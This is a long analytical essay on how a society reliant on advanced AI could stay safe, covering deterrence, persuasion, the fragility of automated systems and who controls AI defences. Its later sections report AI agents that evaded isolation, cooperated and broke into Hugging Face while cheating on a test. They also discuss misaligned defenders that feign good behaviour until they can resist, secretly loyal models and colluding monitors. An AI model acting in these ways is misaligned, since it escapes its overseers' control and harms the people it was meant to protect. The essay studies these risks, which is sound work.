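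The weakest step is the joint examination. The host may worry about a hidden transmitter, and its rival may worry that the host has found a way to feed the inspector false data. Nobody can yet read the aims of a large AI model reliably from its internal workings, so one side could train a hidden loyalty into the inspector without the other side finding it. If the inspector reports a violation, the accused government will deny it, and the inspector can't produce any evidence because it can't reveal what it saw. Such an inspector would be most useful to governments that want to keep a treaty and fear only that the other side is cheating. It would be less useful for persuading third countries to punish a cheat.

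Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small clique might use better coordination tools to gain power and keep it. Plotters have always had to worry that one of them would talk or change sides. A tool that let people hold one another to an agreement would help plotters as much as peacemakers.

Tools for making binding commitments could also encourage extortion. Once a government has handed a threat to a machine that is certain to carry it out if the victim refuses, the victim does best to give in. The victim can protect itself only by first binding itself never to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both do so before learning what the other has done, the machine carries out the threat. People might also use such tools to lock in answers to important questions before they are wise enough to answer them well.

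### Knowledge against persuasion

A correct warning helps only if people believe it, and AI has become better than human experts at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

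The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved them about 13 points further. Eight more hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person relative to a neutral chat, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

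The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of factual claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted a speaker's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

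An accurate warning might not persuade the public just because it is accurate. If an AI warned that a profitable product was dangerous and the manufacturer's AI denied it, the public might side with whichever AI made more claims.

But participants in these experiments heard from only one persuader at a time, and they had no AI of their own to check the persuader's claims. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign might need to repeat the conversation many times to keep people persuaded. AI can also persuade people of things that are true. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

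Knowledge is most likely to survive persuasive AI when events soon test it. A forecaster with 10,000 graded predictions has a record that persuasion can't fake, so a health minister can rely on it without following the forecaster's argument. That should protect knowledge about outbreaks, harvests and storms. It would do much less to protect a warning about an unprecedented weapon, because nobody has a record of predicting those. A post-AI civilisation might therefore become very good at anticipating familiar dangers while the most persuasive AI settled its arguments about new ones. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a misaligned AI could also use its persuasive skill on the people responsible for checking it.

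### Why great powers might fight

Rivals can fail to cooperate even when both fully understand the danger, and war is a clear example. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon reasons that because war is destructive, there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides would have preferred. He argues that states fail to reach it mainly because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or because one of them can't credibly promise to respect the settlement later.

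Suppose two states are competing over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 30 to each, and both would prefer any division that gave them more than that. Now suppose everyone expects AI to raise one state's chance of victory to 90% next year. War would then be worth 70 to that state and less than nothing to its rival, so the rising state could demand almost everything without fighting. The rival therefore does better to fight now, while war is still worth 30 to it. The rising state could promise an even division next year, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

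AI could make peace more secure by addressing both of Fearon's causes of war. An AI inspector that keeps secrets could confirm that an army is as strong as its government claims without revealing how to defeat it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest that very reliable AI systems might enforce parts of a treaty. If both states ran their most advanced AI on chips that stopped working when either state exceeded an agreed limit, the promise to share next year would be more credible.

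Without such arrangements, AI could make the problem much worse, because a short lead in automation could soon become a very large lead in production. The state falling behind would have to decide whether to attack while it still could.

Nuclear weapons currently discourage that kind of attack, largely because an attacker can't expect to find all of its victim's missile submarines. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. It rises to 35% if the chance of finding each one is 90%, and to 90% if that chance is 99%. Detection would therefore have to be nearly perfect to remove the deterrent. But the searches might not be independent, since a new sensor or method of analysis that found one submarine might well find the rest.

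Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that even powerful AI would let a state carry out a first strike with confidence. Submarines are hard to find in large, opaque oceans, the other side can use AI to hide, and no government can test a complete first strike in advance. But leaders who merely fear losing their deterrent might spread their weapons more widely or prepare to launch them at the first warning, and both measures make an accident more likely.

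Speed is another danger. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five. Better software might have recognised the error at once, but it might also have left nobody with the time or authority to question it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Current models also don't seem especially cautious. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had leading AI models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and reported in 2026 that in about 95% of the games at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. This is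 weak evidence about real crises, because the models may have treated the exercise as just a game.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project. They might start with spying and covert interference in training, then launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

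The three think this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke sabotage, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI inspectors that protect secrets.

Critics object that sabotage is a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with the Cold War soon after the proposal appeared, and Jason Ross Arnold has argued that rivals may not be able to tell how close a project is to success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values dominance at 10 and would lose 1 if saboteurs wrecked its data centre. Pursuing dominance is worthwhile unless the saboteurs have a better than 91% chance of stopping it. If failure instead meant nuclear retaliation, with a loss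 of 1,000, even a 1% chance would deter the government. Sabotage therefore has to be almost certain to work, and it will be less certain if AI progress comes from better algorithms that a small team can develop in secret.

Saboteurs could try again after a failure, and a government might fear that sabotage would escalate into war. Both points make the deterrent stronger than in the example, but the second does so by making war more likely. A state that lost its most valuable industry to a missile strike might well retaliate, and it might also accuse a rival of sabotage after an ordinary accident. Hendrycks has defended the proposal as the best available option. It could plausibly buy time for negotiations, but relying on it for decades would be dangerous.

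### Interceptors in orbit

A large lead in space could weaken nuclear deterrence even if missile submarines stayed hidden. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss this in a November 2026 podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) summarises. They think the United States could have around 99% of the world's orbital launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in regular service. The United States also plans a missile defence system, Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space.

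Such interceptors would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, a period of only three to five minutes. Because the interceptors circle the Earth, most are in the wrong place at any moment. A defender would need, by rough estimate, about a thousand in orbit for each missile an enemy could launch at once from the same area. Stopping 300 missiles would then take about 300,000 interceptors. If each weighed a tonne and a Starship carried 100 tonnes, launching them would take 3,000 flights. Today's space industry could not realistically manage that many, but an automated economy that doubled in size every year perhaps could.

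Rivals could fight back in ways such as jamming, hacking, using ground-based lasers and attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to undermine other countries' deterrents but not to use it. Other governments couldn't count on that restraint. Like the weaker state in Fearon's problem, they would have to decide whether to act while the interceptors were still being launched. Parrack and Davidson think the prospect of a space race could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if the race never happens.

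### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No such bargain exists yet. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official announcements. The main difference is that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led a first round of talks that month, and the governments set the next for 27 November.

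President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. That would go further than the promise of 2024, but VOA reports that no written statement includes it. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that the countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying. Nor has either explained whether a general who approved a whole campaign in advance would count as being involved in each strike.

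The incident channel is more concrete, though it also needs a good deal of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He expects a typical incident to involve an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without permission. In 2026, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models did break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital or power grid, a quick and believable explanation from Washington could keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack.

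Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on at present. The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. A hotline doesn't address the fear of falling permanently behind, and neither government has announced any inspections that would show how close its rival is to a decisive lead.

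## Would a highly automated society be harder or easier to break?

When warnings and diplomacy fail to prevent a disaster, how well a society copes depends on how much keeps working and how soon people can restore the rest. Automation would probably help in disasters that harm people but spare machines, such as pandemics, but would probably make things worse in those that hit electricity, chips or software. The size of each effect depends heavily on how people design the automation.

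### Production without workers

In spring 2020 Covid-19 spread through American meatpacking plants, where people work shoulder to shoulder. So many plants closed or slowed that by the end of April the country was processing over a third less beef and pork than a year earlier. Grain farmers, who work mostly alone in large machines, brought in a normal harvest that autumn. If machines did nearly all the work, an economy could keep producing while everybody stayed at home. Governments could then close workplaces for as long as an outbreak required, which would also help contain it.

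The Japanese company Fanuc already has robots that build other robots, unattended, for up to 30 days at a time. But no robot can yet handle unpredictable repairs, such as finding a worn bearing in a flooded pumping station. Until one can, automated production will depend on a few technicians. That can be worse than depending on many workers, because a plant with five technicians may stop when three fall ill, while one with 1,000 workers can lose 200 and carry on slowly.

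Automated industry might also make medicines quickly. In 2016 a team at MIT described a refrigerator-sized machine that could make hundreds or thousands of doses a day of any of four common medicines. It needed the right starting chemicals and a known recipe for each drug. Responding to a new disease would take a machine that could make almost any drug or vaccine from basic ingredients, and nobody has one.

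Food can already be made without sunlight, but not on the scale a global catastrophe would require. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, soot or dust could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. The Finnish company Solar Foods uses electricity to grow edible bacteria on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Its first factory, opened in 2024, can make 160 tonnes of powder a year, enough protein for about 6,000 people. Supplying the whole world would take more than a million such factories, and people would have to build them before their food stores ran out. Only an automated industry that could rapidly expand itself might manage that.

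Some spare parts are much easier to get than others. When an Italian hospital ran out of valves for its breathing equipment in March 2020, local engineers copied the design and 3D-printed about 100 within days. But a large power transformer can take over two years to arrive, and most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan.

Designs are easy to store, but a design is often not enough to make the thing again. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret warhead material, in 1989. When it needed more, few records and few experienced workers remained. A new plant followed the old process and produced material that didn't work properly. Engineers eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers hadn't known this. An AI system that had learned such a craft by practice could preserve it better than any manual,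 because people could copy the system to a thousand sites. But today's AI systems have little of this practical skill, and a stored copy is useless without a working computer and electricity.

### Longer chains of dependence

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* suggests that ordinary, useful technologies could cause civilisation to collapse as they accumulate, even if nobody invents what Bostrom calls a black ball, a single technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

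His main example is farming. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. If one of these failed, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour who was unaffected. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, remote servers and software that orders supplies. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left, and neighbours who use the same servers can't help.

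If a system needs every one of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is:

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system needs every part to work and each part independently fails 1% of the time, a system with three parts fails about 3% of the time and one with 100 parts fails about 63% of the time. Real systems do better because people find substitutes and make repairs, but Manheim says the same tendency appears in more complex models.

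Companies have too little reason to fix the problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, even if its failure would ruin many others, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for society. It may not even know where the danger lies. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Moderate spending on safety can even make things worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed a weakness. People then build several more layers on top before a large failure comes. By then, the older equipment may have been scrapped and the people who knew how to use it may have retired.

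Manheim gives no probability of collapse and thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. The French famine that began in 1693 also gives some reason to doubt that simpler societies were sturdier. It killed over a million people, even though France had short supply chains and largely local farming. Long supply chains now bring food to regions where the harvest has failed. They have made common disasters less deadly, but it is unclear whether they have made rare ones much worse.

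Manheim lists three developments that would refute his argument, and AI might bring about all of them. New technologies might favour robustness over efficiency, wealth might grow faster than demand and make spare capacity easy to afford, or hidden weaknesses might become easy to find. An AI system that could trace every supplier's suppliers would have found the pigment factory in advance. But companies or states in fierce competition might spend the extra wealth on competing and keep no reserves.

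### When the backups fail together

A backup protects people only if it still works when the main system fails. Suppose any one of ten systems could keep a country's hospitals supplied, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10²⁰. If they are copies that fail because of the same fault, the chance is 1 in 100.

| Ten systems, each failing 1% of the time | Average number failing | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
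|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| One in 100 of each system's failures comes from a shared fault | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All failures come from a shared fault | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, so the three arrangements might look equivalent to someone who checks only the average. With copies, something goes wrong less often, but when it does, they all fail together. The middle row is probably the most realistic, and it shows how little sharing it takes to ruin a set of backups. If one failure in 100 is shared, total failure is 10 quadrillion (10^16) times as likely as it would be with full independence.

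Backups in nature tend to differ from one another. Many species can fill the same role in an ecosystem, and a disease that kills one may spare the others. Engineers usually back up a machine or program with a second copy, which doesn't protect against a design mistake because both copies contain it. Even competing products can share a weakness. The Spectre flaws affected chips from rival makers because all of them sped up their processors by guessing which instructions would come next.

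AI makes this worse if thousands of services run on a handful of models. Switching to another company's model may help less than customers expect. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

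Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that AI systems could still malfunction occasionally even if the alignment problem were solved. They worry especially about failures that cascade between AI systems and the ordinary machinery connected to them.

### A faulty update in July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update with a programming error, which crashed the Windows computers that installed it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers couldn't download a correction. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that repairing each computer required direct manual access to it.

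Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The disruption was so wide because the companies and public bodies that use CrowdStrike's Falcon software run many critical services.

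Tully and colleagues were already monitoring American hospitals over the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they could measure what happened. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The researchers measured connections, not patients' health, so they couldn't tell how many people came to harm. Some hospitals may also have had ways of coping that outsiders couldn't detect.

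The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies at $5.4 billion. That figure excludes Microsoft's losses, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. Gorelick (2024) reports that insurers expected to cover only a small part of the damage. Within a week, more than 97% of the affected Windows machines were back online.

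The outage supports both sides. One company's mistake, in a product meant to protect its customers, disrupted a third of the hospitals in the study. China, where few organisations used CrowdStrike, largely escaped. But society recovered quickly, because the fault harmed no people and plenty of technicians were available to go from machine to machine and fix them. In a more automated society, the systems that normally repair computers might run on the computers that had crashed.

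### People as a different kind of backup

People who can operate equipment by hand can help a society recover from a cyberattack, because malicious software can't control them. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. A company that replaced those engineers with software and removed the manual switches would save money in ordinary years, but it couldn't recover this way. People are also a barrier to a hostile AI as long as it needs them to keep the power stations running, because it can't hack them as it could software.

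This makes even mediocre human backups valuable. If an automated system fails in 1% of emergencies, the staff who take over fail 20% of the time, and the two failures are independent, both fail in 0.2% of emergencies. If the staff lose practice and fail 60% of the time, both fail in 0.6%. Even these out-of-practice staff are a better backup than a second copy of the system with the same faults, because both copies would fail in the same 1% of emergencies.

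There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI, but it is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the most discussed study, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

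The patients and doctors weren't assigned at random, so something else may explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The number of adenomas per procedure didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. A randomised trial had also found that the same type of AI didn't help doctors, so it would be odd for them to come to depend on it.

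Experiments with learners find similar effects. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. People chose whether to ask, so weaker learners may have asked more often, though the researchers tried to account for initial ability. The results also suggest that people's scores with AI overstate how well they would do without it, so an employer who only sees staff working with AI could badly misjudge how they would cope with an outage.

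This loss of skill isn't inevitable. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, students who had used it scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers avoided most of this harm.

Loss of skill also doesn't necessarily make society more fragile. In the example above, suppose the staff are out of practice because the automated system now fails in only 0.1% of emergencies. The system and the staff then both fail in 0.06% of emergencies, which is safer than before. But engineers can measure a system's reliability often on ordinary days but rarely in a catastrophe, when it is most likely to face untested conditions.

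### What governments have done

AI companies can limit what their models do, but these limits become less effective as more people build or download models of their own. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that society should reduce the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. Society can make harmful uses harder, prevent the initial damage, or limit the harm that follows. If terrorists used AI to attack a power grid, for example, backup generators in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid would limit the consequences.

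Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. People identify and assess the risks, do the same for possible responses, then carry out the best responses and measure whether they work. What they learn informs the next assessment. Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" as a society's capacity to keep going through this cycle, which is broader than the ability to withstand a single shock. The main difficulty is speed, since society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and even a five-year cycle that began with the AI of 2026 would not finish until 2031.

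Governments have since made more progress on collecting information than on acting on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review these efforts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a European code of practice and promised to report serious AI incidents to the EU. A California law covers the reporting of critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The American government has funded work to translate old, insecure software into a safer programming language, and Britain's AISI has offered up to £4 million in grants to protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience. Known spending on resilience is still small compared with investment in AI. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure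 project has pledges of $500 billion over four years.

Bengio and colleagues sort measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover afterwards, or change so that the next one does less damage. They think AI could help with all four, for instance by improving disaster forecasts and speeding up drug development. But they find little concrete evidence about how well most measures work against harms from AI. They also warn against strengthening one system in isolation. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

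### Designing for failure

The CrowdStrike outage suggests that installing updates in stages would be a simple improvement. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards. But staging also delays urgent security repairs, so an organisation under attack may have to risk a bad update to close a dangerous flaw.

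Using several different systems also has a drawback, because each has its own flaws and a thief needs only one way in. It is still worthwhile for preventing a collapse, since an attacker would have to break all of the systems at once. The best backup for an AI system is probably a simple device that doesn't use AI, such as a mechanical valve that closes when the pressure gets too high.

The parts of a resilient society would also be able to run and restart independently. When almost all of Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants that needed no outside supply and electricity from France and Morocco. Most people had power again by the next morning. If the same AI controlled every country's grid and failed everywhere, no neighbour could help. Recovery would be even harder if the AI needed the grid to run and the grid needed the AI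 to restart. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, which would also limit how far a malfunction could spread.

Having a person work alongside every machine is an expensive way to preserve human skill, and it can make ordinary work worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reviews research in which people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger than the person. It may be better to let AI do the routine work and have people practise without it, as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator.

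These precautions cost money every year and are rarely needed, so competing companies will tend to skip them unless laws or insurers require them. A single ruler could order them, but might prefer one standard system that is easier to control. A government could test how fragile its country had become by switching off the AI in one district for a day, on a date announced in advance, and seeing what stopped working.

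## Who would control its defences, and could they become a danger?

A government can switch off the AI in one district for a day only if it still controls the AI. Keeping that control matters more as the defences get stronger. A system able to stop every terrorist, hostile army and rogue machine could also stop anybody who tried to switch it off, and whoever commanded it could use it against the public. James Madison described the same problem in 1788, when he wrote that a government must be able to control the governed but must also control itself.

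It therefore helps to ask whom a defence protects. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, called itself the shield and sword of the ruling party, and for nearly forty years it protected the party well, mainly against the country's own citizens. The defences of a post-AI civilisation could likewise protect a ruler, a company or the AI systems themselves while leaving most people in more danger than before.

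### Defenders with aims of their own

According to the argument about misaligned defenders, fast attacks require fast responses, so AI defenders will need broad access to networks and weapons, and permission to act without waiting for human approval. Developers can't yet verify a capable AI system's goals. A system whose goals differed from theirs would have a reason to behave well while people could correct it and to resist once they couldn't, by which time it would already have the weapons.

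Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. They expect competition to bring society into this state. They doubt that anyone can rule out every trigger, so they advise governments to prepare to live with the danger indefinitely, using constant monitoring, emergency plans and tight permissions. A civilisation that relied on AI for its defence would enter this state deliberately, because the AI would need access and permissions to do its job.

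Armies could also overthrow their governments, but in many countries none has tried in living memory. AI defenders might be easier to trust than generals, because engineers can test copies of a system in thousands of simulated crises, give each system a narrow job and have other systems monitor it. A program that looks for viruses in sewage, for example, doesn't need to seize power to do its job. This argument is good where narrow systems are enough, but weaker for systems that plan military campaigns or command other systems. It also assumes that the monitoring systems won't cooperate with the systems they monitor.

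The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been in contact despite efforts to isolate them, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, the Greek news site Newsbeast reports, and OpenAI delayed training its most advanced models.

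The incident is a reason not to assume that AI systems will keep one another in check, because agents that should have worked separately cooperated on an attack that no person had ordered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the written reasoning of an agent that recognised the attack was arguably unauthorised but stayed focused on the goal. People were not much better at keeping watch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

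The attack is much weaker evidence that future AI systems will seek power. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for it, and people regained control. The attack belongs near the mild end of Stix and colleagues' scale, which runs from deviations that people can easily contain to human extinction. OpenAI asked for the independent review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), to cover only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). We also can't tell from a single incident how often better-trained systems with normal safeguards would behave similarly. By the time AI systems defend a civilisation, researchers will have had longer to work on alignment, but the systems will also be able to do far more damage.

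### A police force for the whole world

Perfectly obedient defences would still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled them. Bostrom's main remedies for a vulnerable world would give somebody enormous power. Preventive policing would stop individuals before they could use a very destructive technology, and global governance would restrain states. The policing would depend on the governance, because if 190 countries monitored their laboratories closely and one didn't, a deadly virus could still come from that one.

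Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could watch through the tag's cameras and send the police. He estimates this would cost around 1% of world output.

No past police state could monitor its whole population, because that would have needed too many police. The Stasi employed roughly one full-time officer for every 180 East Germans and still couldn't listen to everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) estimate in *AGI and Lock-in* that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher working round the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and a watcher for every person on Earth would cost several times the world's annual output. If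 costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the annual cost per person would drop below $100 in about five years. At sixfold per decade, the slowest rate Finnveden and colleagues cite, it would take almost forty years.

Bostrom thinks protection from a black ball is a considerable reason to want such policing, but he doesn't claim it is decisive, since the same system could keep a despot in power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists have a 1% chance per decade of killing billions of people, and that the survivors would always rebuild. Close policing cuts that to 0.1% but adds a 0.5% chance per decade that someone seizes the system and rules forever. The total risk of disaster falls from 1% to 0.6% per decade, but the risk of *existential* catastrophe rises from zero to 0.5% per decade, or about 5% per century. The policing makes people alive today safer but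 increases the risk to everyone who might live later.

Policing and governance strong enough to work everywhere would amount to a singleton. This could be an elected world government or a treaty with its own means of enforcement, rather than a dictatorship. But Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning about a totalitarian world government. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its leaders could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could avoid all change, which is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten them. Assadi also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's concern that a world government would slowly decay for lack of competitors. Such a government might keep its monopoly on force long after it had lost the competence to stop a pandemic.

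### Taking power without soldiers

Would-be dictators have always needed help from many people. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed nobody else. Insiders at an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and if the army later bought those models, they could pass that loyalty on to the successors they helped to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Some safety measures make that last danger worse. Restricting the most dangerous AI to a handful of trusted users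 protects the public from terrorists, but also gives those users an advantage over everyone else.

AI could also make coups harder. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, ambition or confusion. Engineers could train military AI systems to refuse such orders every time, and bribes or threats to family wouldn't work on them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend explicit rules against helping with coups, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful AI for more than one part of government. If these safeguards worked, they would be better than what most countries have now. But auditors can't yet detect a well-hidden loyalty reliably, and the rules have to be in force before a government hands its army over to machines, because a leader who already had a loyal machine army could ignore them.

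### Watchers that watch each other

Privacy and security conflict less if machines can monitor for dangers without showing people the data they collect. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, reject ordinary top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. Letting everyone watch everyone, including rulers, would limit abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automated monitors that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects something on a list agreed in advance.

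William Binney, a senior official at the American National Security Agency, tried an early version called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, and officials could decrypt someone's data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. These protections lasted only as long as the people in charge wanted them. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without the protections eventually replaced it.

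Dividing control makes that kind of reversal harder. Suppose five independent bodies each hold part of a key, any three can unlock the data, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is under 1%, compared with 10% if a single body held the whole key. But if all five took advice from the same AI model, a hidden flaw in that model could corrupt them all at once.

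Peterson and colleagues would go further than monitoring. They worry about weapons that might one day be built with atomic precision, and they propose a defence of many systems that watch one another and quickly disable any that malfunction. Engineers would publish the design so anyone could look for hidden tricks. Every country would switch on its part at the same time so nobody gained a lead. Engineers could start designing the defence early, since they will probably be able to simulate such weapons before they can be built.

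In principle this would protect everyone equally, but power would still be concentrated. Peterson and colleagues write that the finished system would hold "an effective monopoly of force", so someone would still have to decide what rules it enforced. A powerful coalition could rewrite the rules if they were easy to change, but making them hard to change could leave a mistake in place for centuries.

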